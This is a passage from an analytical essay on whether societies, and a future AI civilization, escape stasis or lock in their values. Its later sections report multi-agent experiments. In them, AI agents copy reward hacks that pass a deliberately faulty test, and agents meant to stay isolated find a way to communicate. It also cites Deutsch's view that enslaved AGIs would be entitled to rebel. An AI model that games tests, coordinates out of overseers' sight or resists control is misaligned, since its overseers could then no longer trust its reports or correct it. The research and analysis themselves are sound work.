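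The argument can show that intelligence was insufficient without correctly identifying what static societies lacked, but it must identify this to show that other minds are at risk. If these societies lacked only a stable climate for farming, the case would have no bearing on a society of machines. But slavery persisted in rich, literate empires, which suggests that something else was missing as well.

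New minds might inherit a tradition of criticism from their makers, as Deutsch hopes. But an optimist who relies on this concedes that they would need to inherit it, which is what the counterexample was meant to establish.

### Whether the escape was likely

*Gradualist Progress and The Beginning of Infinity* argues, against Deutsch, that progress was inevitable and that the delay before humanity escaped static societies was the early part of an exponential curve, which merely looks flat. Galileo needed a telescope, which needed skilled lens-makers, and the machines of 1700 depended on tools from the fifteenth century and materials from the sixteenth. Euclid, Ptolemy, Ibn al-Haytham and the medieval friar Roger Bacon had each supplied part of the scientific method. The essay adds that if people had suddenly discovered a new way of thinking, they should have applied it to every subject at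 once, but it first took hold in optics and astronomy.

The point about optics and astronomy counts against a single sudden change of outlook. But the rest of the argument shows only that each step needed the ones before it, not that each step made the next one certain. Ibn al-Haytham died around 1040, and Galileo first turned a telescope on the sky in 1609. For much of the time in between, people had most of the ingredients.

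Several societies also seem to have started to escape stasis and then stopped. *The Two Most Tragic Moments in History* describes two, Athens and Florence, which Deutsch calls "mini-Enlightenments". Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BCE, and the Spartans installed thirty oligarchs who killed or exiled hundreds of people. In Florence, the friar Girolamo Savonarola ran a religious police state for four years. On Shrove Tuesday 1497, his followers burned mirrors, musical instruments, paintings and books in the main square. Both regimes soon fell, but according to the essay, neither city regained its trust in new ideas. Deutsch thinks that if either mini-Enlightenment had lasted, people would be exploring the stars by now.

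The dates don't fit this story very well. Plato founded his school in Athens about 17 years after the city surrendered, and Aristotle founded his there half a century later. Michelangelo carved his *David* in Florence after Savonarola's death, Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* nearby in 1513, and the Medici were employing Galileo in 1610. Both openings faded over generations rather than ending in a single disaster, and some of the work moved elsewhere, as Greek mathematics did to Alexandria.

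Still, an opening that depends on one city is fragile. An escape from a static society was probably much more likely to last in the divided Europe that Mokyr describes, where critics could move to another country. How likely such conditions were to arise is a separate question.

### Goldstone's efflorescences

Economic history has more cases. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls a period when a premodern society's population, living standards, cities and technology all grow an *efflorescence*. His examples in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002) include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China, none of which led to an industrial society.

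In a later article, *Urbanization, Citizenship, and Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Goldstone collects estimates of income per head in the richest regions of Europe and China. The estimates are in international dollars, which adjust for what money could buy.

| Region | Year | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced part of China | 1050 | $1,706 |
| Northern and central Italy | 1450 | $1,872 |
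| Most advanced part of China | 1700 | $1,906 |
| Netherlands | 1800 | $1,974 |
| Great Britain | 1800 | $2,080 |

Goldstone sees a ceiling at about $2,000, which societies repeatedly approached without breaking through. He thinks classical Greece and Roman Italy also came fairly close. Britain had only just reached it in 1800, but it had steam engines by then and kept growing. He credits Parliament's victory over the Crown, which protected religious and intellectual freedom and let scientific culture mix with the culture of craftsmen and merchants. In his 2002 article, he considers this combination unlikely to have developed anywhere else.

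If Goldstone is right, luck played a large part in the escape. Parliament won partly because William of Orange invaded in 1688. A storm drove back his first attempt, but on the second an east wind carried his fleet down the Channel and kept the king's ships from getting out to stop it. The sociologist Joseph Bryant objected that a sudden, accidental leap to modernity makes no sense, because a change on that scale needs long preparation. Goldstone answered that this assumes large changes always grow continuously out of earlier ones.

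But his figures fit more than one explanation. In the same estimates, Italy and China fell back after their peaks, while income in the Netherlands rose from $958 in 1400 to $1,974 in 1800 with only one clear setback, which looks more like growth in steps than a fixed limit. Income per head is also a poor measure of knowledge in societies where extra food mostly led to population growth. China had about three times as many people in 1800 as in 1100, so its farmers must have gained some knowledge, even though income per head was lower. The Chinese figures also simply assume that the ratio of income in the richest region to income in the whole country stayed the same.

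Goldstone's argument for luck is stronger for industry than for the tradition of criticism, because the escape in science began before Parliament's victory and partly outside Britain. Galileo worked in Italy, and Newton published the *Principia* in 1687, the year before William landed. A failed invasion might have delayed the steam engine, but astronomers would still have had the law of gravity.

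It isn't clear how many static societies have opened up. Edwards (2013) claims in *Economic Revolution* that Song China began an economic revolution almost a thousand years before England did, though China's grew more slowly and did not rest on science. Other societies may have been on their way to escaping stasis when Europeans arrived. The peoples of the Americas had independently developed farming, cities and writing, and nobody will know what they would have done next, because Europeans conquered them. The first lasting escape probably prevented any later ones from being independent of it.

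### Estimating the rate of escape

One could try to estimate the odds of a lasting escape from the one case we have. If lasting escapes happen independently at a constant average rate, and the expected number in 300,000 years is *m*, then the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−*m*) and the chance of seeing exactly one is *m*e^(−*m*).

The usual 95 per cent range excludes rates that would make the actual result too unlikely. If *m* is above 5.57, there is less than a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one escape or none. If *m* is below 0.0253, there is less than a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Dividing 300,000 years by these two numbers gives a range from one escape per 54,000 years to one per 12 million years.

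This range covers almost every opinion. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If a species like ours faced extinction at that average rate, its chance of escaping stasis before going extinct would be 95 per cent at the fast end of the range and 8 per cent at the slow end.

Even this wide range is too precise, because the rate surely changed over time. All the known openings, from Greece onwards, fall within the last 2,600 years or so. At a constant rate, any particular opening would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of coming so late, and five or six doing so would be far less likely still. Earlier openings may have left no record, but it is more likely that writing, cities and larger populations raised the rate.

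One could instead assume that every year of a person's life carries the same chance of starting a lasting escape. By Kremer's figures, people had lived about 1.27 trillion person-years by 1700. The same method then gives a range from one escape per 228 billion person-years to one per 50 trillion. The number of calendar years before an escape would then depend on how many people are alive.

| World population | Fast end of range | Slow end of range |
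|---|---|---|
| 2 million (average before farming) | 114,000 years | 25 million years |
| 600 million (in 1700) | 380 years | 84,000 years |

Both assumptions are based on the same single event, but the waits that people in 1700 should have expected under each differ by a factor of more than a hundred. One escape doesn't show which assumption is right, and both leave out institutions, which may matter most.

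Estimates of how often societies escape also face a selection effect, because only people in a society that has escaped would ask the question. If toolmaking species arose on a million planets and nearly all of them died out in static societies, the few that escaped would each find one escape in their past and might conclude that escapes are fairly common. The physicist Brandon Carter made a similar point in 1983 about the evolution of intelligence, which observers are bound to find on their own planet however rare it is.

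Because of this selection effect, the calculation should include only histories of 300,000 years that contain at least one escape. Of these, the proportion with exactly one is *m*/(e^*m* − 1), which approaches 100 per cent as *m* gets smaller. Survivors should therefore expect to see a single escape even if escapes are extraordinarily rare. The range no longer has a slow end, and its fast end moves only from one escape per 54,000 years to one per 56,000. The long wait is still evidence that escapes are not easy, since easy ones would have come sooner and more often. But the fact that humans escaped can't rule out that most species like ours never do.

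## Whether an AI civilization could become static

If species like ours can stay in static societies until they die out, artificial minds might do the same. Deutsch raised this possibility in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, where he imagined researchers trying to create an AGI by evolving a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He thought the experiment would be the most immoral in history if it succeeded, because nobody knows how to run it without causing vast suffering. He added that nobody knows how to prevent a static culture from evolving either.

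The danger would be greatest in an *AI civilization*, a society made up mostly of artificial minds that run their own affairs, because humans might no longer have the power to correct its errors.

### Minds ruled by reward and punishment

Deutsch thinks that prehistoric people all had the same aim in life, to get rewards and avoid punishments. By adulthood, he writes, they had "in effect been reduced to AIs", highly skilled at acting out their culture but unable to consider changing it. In his view, such treatment doesn't harm present-day AI programs, because they aren't people. Programmers have improved chess engines by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position instead of a win, or could invent a new game. Building it without that freedom would cripple it, and Deutsch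 calls a stream of externally imposed rewards and punishments "poison" to such a mind.

His remedy is to treat AGIs as people, with full human rights and the same membership of an open society as everyone else, so that they could choose their own rewards. He expects that some AGIs would rebel if their makers enslaved them, and thinks they would be entitled to.

AI developers have done almost the opposite. They train language models to predict human text, then reward them for answers that people or other programs score highly. The resulting models can still deal with some new problems. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites AI systems that generate and test hypotheses in experimental biology. He also describes a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and divided up the work. Deutsch could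 answer that these systems are still not universal explainers, but his claim about poison now looks too broad. Rewards may damage only the kinds of thinking that trainers discourage, so a mind could be very inventive about reaching its goals and never question them.

### How artificial minds would differ

Customs drift even when everyone wants to keep them, because people can't copy a mind exactly. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, starts from the fact that computers can copy a digital mind exactly and use spare copies to repair any damage. To see how well this works, suppose a mind takes up a trillion bits, each with a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than real hardware. Once a year, a program compares all the copies and resets each bit to the majority value.

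| Copies | Wrong bits after repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion a year |
| 11 | About 440 a year |
| 21 | One in about 31,000 years |
| 31 | One in about 380 billion years |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one fire can't destroy them all. Deutsch points out that copying oneself is expensive, because the copy needs hardware to run on. This expense limits how many minds can be active, but a stored copy needs very little hardware, so it doesn't limit how long their values can last. Exact copying therefore makes stasis much more likely.

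The absence of new generations also makes stasis more likely, though probably less strongly. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, a civilization of immortal minds would lose this source of progress, and so would one that chose its successors' values for them. MacAskill adds that a dictator of such a society might not need to spy on anyone, because he could design citizens who approved of him.

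The evidence on how much deaths contribute to ideological change is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the succession of new leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Abolition doesn't fit Planck's rule very well. Many adults must have changed their minds, because the British campaign against the slave trade succeeded within twenty years.

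An AI civilization might contain billions of minds but only a few different ones. Törnberg warns that agents built on the same model may share its errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence. If *n* judges make errors that have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the average of their judgments is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. A thousand judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. A vote among copies removes individual slips but keeps whatever they all get wrong. It also outvotes a copy that happens to notice a shared mistake.

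Training could suppress criticism quickly and deliberately, whereas anti-rational memes needed many generations to do so. A developer can try many training methods and keep those that stop a model from raising an awkward objection, perhaps intending only to make it more pleasant to use. Training could also reward models for criticism, but Deutsch illustrates a difficulty with this by imagining a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term. Similarly, a model rewarded for objecting may learn to make only the objections its examiners like.

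Whether an AI civilization becomes static depends largely on whether one power controls it or several do. If there is only one, critics have nowhere to flee and nobody can see how another system works. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Several powers make error correction more likely, provided that minds, or at least ideas, can move between them.

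The amount of thinking an AI civilization could do also favors error correction. The estimate based on person-years puts a lasting escape from a static society at between 228 billion and 50 trillion person-years. A billion artificial minds that each thought a hundred times as fast as a person would live through 100 billion person-years every calendar year, so they would reach the low end of that range in a little over two years and the high end in 500. But this counts them as a billion different people. If most are copies of one another, the effective number of person-years is far smaller. The minds assigned to suppress dissent would also think a hundred times as fast.

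Finally, an AI civilization could record every decision and the reasons for it, so it need not forget its past errors as the Gonja, relying on oral history, forgot two of their founder's sons. These records should help critics, unless a single ruler keeps them and can alter them or search them for the first signs of doubt.

### How to preserve values for a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Written rules are weak, they argue, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think about a technology that didn't exist in their time. A civilization with AGI could store whole minds instead, either emulations of human brains or AIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. Whenever a hard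 case came up, it could start a fresh copy and ask. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

Storing values perfectly doesn't stop active minds from changing theirs. An AI that works in the world has to learn, and if its values are spread across its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this:

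- The institution could often reset its AIs to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- AIs working on long research projects could need approval from copies that had thought much less about the subject, and so had less chance to change their minds.
- Before a major decision, several copies of the original mind could hear the facts in different orders and then argue about what to do.
- If some argument kept changing the minds of AIs that heard it, the institution could keep it away from all of them.

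In an extreme case, the institution could halt philosophy and even technological progress. This would amount to a deliberately designed anti-rational meme.

The institution would also have to survive disasters and enemies. It could keep copies of everything important around the world, and run on nuclear power or stored energy if a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact darkened the sky for years. Many past regimes fell because their soldiers or officials turned against them, but loyal AIs could do those jobs and watch everyone else.

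This argument depends on large assumptions. AGI must do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Someone must solve the alignment problem, at least for AIs of roughly human ability. The institution must start with uncontested military and economic dominance and want to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such lock-in is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it. They are confident about storing values and defending the institution, but less sure about alignment and drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens.

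Their doubts about drift are reasonable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could promise that its AI systems will never help it trample on others, notes that steering AI behavior reliably is already hard. Making the behavior last through many generations of AI systems would presumably be harder. But values that drift by accident may get worse, so if lock-in failed, that wouldn't mean anyone had corrected an error.

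Finnveden and colleagues also allow that if careful moral reasoning always led to similar conclusions, institutions that kept doing philosophy couldn't lock in very different values. This is roughly what the optimist believes. But an institution could still preserve its errors by refusing to do philosophy, so the optimist must show both that inquiry works and that general intelligences will keep inquiring.

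A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can expect to stay in power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure another forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. But doubling the periods isn't enough by itself. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. So permanent lock-in requires a regime to keep improving its hold on power faster than new threats appear.

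### Which causes of human stasis would carry over

Most of the material explanations of human stasis would not apply to AIs. They would not need a stable climate for farming. Exact copying would eliminate the copying loss in Henrich's model, so even a handful of AIs could keep everything they knew. They would also have writing from the start and, with enough computers, no shortage of inventors.

Too much contact could be a worse problem for AIs than it was for people. A civilization whose minds shared every discovery at once would always be as connected as Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups, which got stuck. Törnberg also cites formal models in which more communication makes a group settle on an answer too early.

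AIs might find it easier to escape customs like footbinding, which no family could safely give up alone. MacAskill suggests that if people could read an AI's goals directly, countries could sign treaties and build AIs to enforce them. Reading goals directly could also let many minds abandon a bad custom together, as Chinese families did by pledging to give up footbinding.

Slavery lasted partly because it served the interests of the powerful, and artificial minds could have such interests too. These interests could preserve slavery again if some artificial minds owned others or if humans owned them all. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AIs might be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters in its own right. If so, constantly resetting and testing them to keep them loyal could be a moral catastrophe. A locked-in institution would have a strong reason to ignore this objection,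 because its survival would depend on the practice.

### Inheriting the tradition of criticism

Deutsch hopes that AGIs will absorb the culture of an open society. Language models make this easier to imagine than it was in 2019. They learn from a large share of what people have written, including the works of Popper, the speeches of abolitionists and several centuries of scientific disputes, and no prehistoric society had a comparable record to learn from.

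Popper doubted that such traditions transplant well, and Polanyi doubted that books alone can pass them on, which counts against this hope. A language model may learn the tradition from text better than a human reader can, because it encounters millions of examples of people criticizing one another's arguments. But the same writings are full of flattery, dogma and obedience, and later training affects which of these habits a model shows. Törnberg gives peer review as an example of a custom that models haven't acquired from text. Human researchers review papers partly because their profession expects it, whereas AI agents have read a great deal about peer review but have no established obligation to do it.

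The inheritance could also shrink before AIs take over. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then relearn them from what those users write. The paper reports that in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the range of concepts in users' messages fell after new GPT versions were released and stayed lower. This is only weak evidence of locked-in error, since people may have started using the new versions for different tasks. The loop would be stronger in an AI civilization, because almost everything new that the minds read would come from minds like themselves.

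AIs would probably learn more from working with human critics than from reading alone. But an AI civilization would have to maintain the tradition of criticism after its human teachers had lost their influence, and Popper thought that even the Greeks had failed to maintain it.

### Whether a static civilization would break down

Deutsch calls an open society "the only stable kind of society". He argues that forcing a mind's creativity into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He considers this fortunate, because it would weaken any AGI that an enemy of civilization had warped. A static AI civilization should therefore sooner or later meet a problem it can't solve.

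Deutsch himself says, though, that static societies lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. An AI civilization could also keep some inventive minds for emergencies, much as he thinks the rulers of static societies kept a little creativity for themselves. Whether this would work depends on whether a mind can go on inventing means without ever questioning ends. The physicist Andrei Sakharov's life supports Deutsch's side, since he helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. But the Soviet government could not return Sakharov to his 1950 state of mind. If it had stored a copy of his mind from that year, it could have had his work on the bomb while avoiding his later dissent.

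Even if a static civilization collapsed, the collapse alone would not correct its errors. After the Western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, the kingdoms that replaced it still kept slaves. An AI civilization might leave no survivors, or it might rebuild itself from stored copies with the same values. A collapse helps only if someone afterwards has better ideas and is free to act on them.

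### Competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but programmers keep changing it, and it "rots" over time. Hanson thinks permanent values would also require some power to take over the world. He finds only one way this could happen in MacAskill's work, which is that a single AI very quickly outgrows everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

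Hanson's examples don't closely resemble the case that worries MacAskill. Firms change as they replace their staff and owners, and none can bring back its founder to settle a dispute. Old software stops working mainly because the machines and programs around it change. Still, Hanson is right that exact copying isn't enough without control, and nobody has shown that a takeover is likely. His point about aliens is little comfort, because a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

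Competition is also a poor way to correct moral errors, because it favors values that help their holders win. If foragers were as equal as Boehm believed, and states with kings and slaves took their land, competition made things worse. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage, for example against "locust-like" ones. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push companies and governments to replace people with AIs, and to displace those that refuse. As people became less necessary, the feedback that now makes institutions serve them would weaken. This could remove many of the critics who might have noticed something going wrong.

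Competition might end even without a winner. MacAskill points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them forever. Many powers could then coexist, each preserving its own errors. Several rivals are still safer than a single ruler because at least one may get something right, but the others would have to be willing to learn from it.

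### Keeping values open to revision

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in the new situations that advanced AI creates. The worst case is a specification that "defends itself against revision". The paper proposes instead that an AI's values should keep developing through its interactions with others. This avoids making a mistake permanent, but whoever controls those interactions could make the values worse.

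*Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic writes in it that humanity doesn't have to get everything about the arrival of powerful AI right, but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from. The company gives high priority to Claude not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. It also expects to revise the document and thinks parts of it may later look deeply wrong. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* suggests that Anthropic should promise to always consult the latest Claude model about changes and to announce publicly when it overrides the model's view. This would protect the model's ability to dissent, though its opinion of a new version of the constitution would partly reflect its training on the old one.

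In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that humans are bad at philosophy, don't realize it, and are too easy to manipulate to build very powerful AI safely. His main reason for hope is that people have nevertheless made moral progress over a very long time, for reasons nobody understands well. He therefore wants to preserve the conditions in which this happened and give nobody the power to derail it permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord agrees with much of this in a reply and would ideally allow thousands of years for such progress, but he worries that giving the process a formal structure could make it easier to get stuck. Another commenter observes that "self-correction" often comes from other people with different blind spots, and fears that a few very similar AIs will come to do much of society's thinking.

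In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes preventing autocracy after AGI arrives, slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and giving AIs good values of their own as well as making them accept correction. He also recommends commitments that are explicitly temporary. When such a commitment expires, its supporters have to argue for it again, which a taboo does not require.

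Protecting openness may take considerable power. MacAskill has written that people need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson answers that any authority strong enough to limit competition while everyone reflects could also freeze values. This is a serious objection to a world government set up to protect openness, but a much weaker one to an expiry date or a right of appeal, which need no single ruler.

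### Critical institutions for AIs

Törnberg gives the most detailed account of what critical institutions for AIs might look like, using science as his example. He would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record each reviewer's judgment before it saw the others'. Authors could appeal to independent judges. Publication would be provisional, and agents would earn rewards for repeating experiments and finding mistakes as well as for new results. If a result failed, the record would show which later papers had relied on it. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research by AI agents, which uses several of these rules. He thinks only experiments can show whether rules that work for humans will work for AIs.

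*A Society of Researchers* (2026) adds that critics tend to yield to peer pressure, so they need independence from the researchers they review and recognition for negative results. It also cites simulated markets in which enforced rules greatly reduced collusion among AI agents, while a written constitution alone had no reliable effect. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists sixteen institutions that a society of agents would need, by analogy with human courts, schools and political bodies.

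*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) borrows a method from foragers. When a hunter named Cephu wronged his band, any member, whatever their rank, could shun him until he conformed. The paper proposes that AI agents report breaches of the rules and that others deal less with the offender until it makes amends. A junior agent could also refuse a request from the agent directing it, or record its disapproval. Nobody yet knows whether disapproval changes how an AI agent behaves. Like the ridicule that Boehm described, these measures would enforce existing rules rather than correct them.

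Törnberg's design has a similar limit. He wants humans to decide what AI societies are for and which risks are acceptable, and to answer to the people affected. Agents could criticize one another's findings freely, but people would remain mainly responsible for finding moral errors in the agents' purposes. This division of labor is sensible while people are in charge, but if an AI civilization ran its own affairs, its members would need some way to challenge those purposes themselves.

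## Whether groups of AI agents correct one another today

Teams of AI agents already write software and look for security flaws, so researchers can test whether the members notice and correct one another's mistakes. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as a file editor, and take many steps without a person directing each one. In these tests, agents often copy a mistake they would have avoided on their own, though a plain objection sometimes stops them.

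### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions before starting it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing a program that recognized the faulty test and gave the wrong answer it expected. Such cheating is a form of *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

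Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the tests had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. The cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

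Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, nearly every agent that saw it cheated too. The figures below come from several experiments that differ in other details, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
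| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no verdict, and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. When the verdict came from the automatic tests instead, most agents copied a cheat even when it had been rejected.

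Vaid suggests that when a cheat is accepted, other agents take this as permission to cheat, and that the cheat also shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. The second effect would explain why rejected cheats spread. It also casts some doubt on the hope that complete records would help an AI civilization avoid past errors, although the record these agents had of the error gave a one-word verdict without a reason.

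Agents carried the habit over to new work only within the same conversation. Those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

### When objections work

A warning worked best before the tests had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, each agent saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, without any test verdicts. When there was no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when one honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, and to 2 when there were two warnings. But a note in the file from an honest agent explaining why it had stopped work made almost no difference.

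Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent in networks where they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 per cent cheated, while 2 per cent of the rest did. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

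Some models copied cheats much less often than others. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Still, Opus 5.5's result is good evidence that language models don't have to copy their peers. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

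In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. They had a language model rewrite messages over many generations and kept the ones that spread best. This is an artificial version of the selection among memes that Deutsch describes. They then gave one of six coding agents such a message and watched the others. A devotion to whales spread more easily than the belief that AIs should dominate humans, which three of the models tested resisted completely. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to these ideas.

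Deutsch's anti-rational memes should be much harder to stop, because they disable their holders' ability to take such a warning seriously. These agents were warned before they encountered the idea, so the result doesn't show whether an agent that had already adopted the idea could be talked out of it.

### Conformity without argument

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly agents follow a majority. They typically put 50 copies of one model in a group, repeatedly showed an agent which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked it to choose. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

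*P* = ½(1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first. The model's own leaning is *h*, and *β* is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group will choose the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, the formula implies that about 94 per cent will go on holding it. With *β* at 2, a group can stay with the second opinion in this way whenever its members' leaning towards the first is weaker than about 0.27.

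For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. The group kept the opinion that the added agents had pushed, although its members leaned the other way. On renewable energy, adding even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

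These agents had no memory and were instructed to reply with only an opinion, so they couldn't give reasons. The study therefore shows how models behave when they can't criticize one another, and they may behave quite differently in an argument. De Marzo and colleagues also call a group "misaligned" when it holds the view its members lean against, whether or not that view is worse. They mention that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AIs, form patterns typical of human networks, but these patterns don't show whether the agents correct one another.

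In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents that could talk to one another had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but private facts held by individual agents should have tipped the decision to the better one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. With most Claude models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85 per cent. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Anthropic reports that every model understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but that the models were not disposed to act on this without prompting.

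Even careful agents can talk one another into a false belief. In the mathematical model behind *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, each agent measures some unknown quantity with random error and also takes account of what others believe. But their beliefs already reflect what it told them earlier, so it counts its own evidence again and becomes too confident. Suppose that there are *N* agents and that each gives every other agent's belief a weight *w*, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The model implies that the group will never settle on the truth if

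(*N* − 1) × *w* > 1.

With 256 agents, a weight of 0.4 per cent is enough. The agents could avoid this by exchanging their measurements instead of their conclusions, or by tracking who learned what from whom. Software could do that fairly easily, though people would find it tedious.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A group is more likely to notice an error if its members have different blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies.

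Comparing models in this way requires a correction for chance, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the measure

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

They also found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model's 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

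Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but all three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Six leading models provided only about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8, but the three strongest judges voting alone were slightly more accurate than the mixed panel, so a more independent panel can be less accurate.

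Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, judges who answer those questions correctly will all appear to make the same three errors. Those would be a large share of the errors for a judge who seems to make only eight in 100. Hossain and colleagues found that changing some of the key at random barely changed their results for ten weaker judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own. On matters of taste, such as which of two texts sounds more natural, the best comparison is with people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that the five best AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people.

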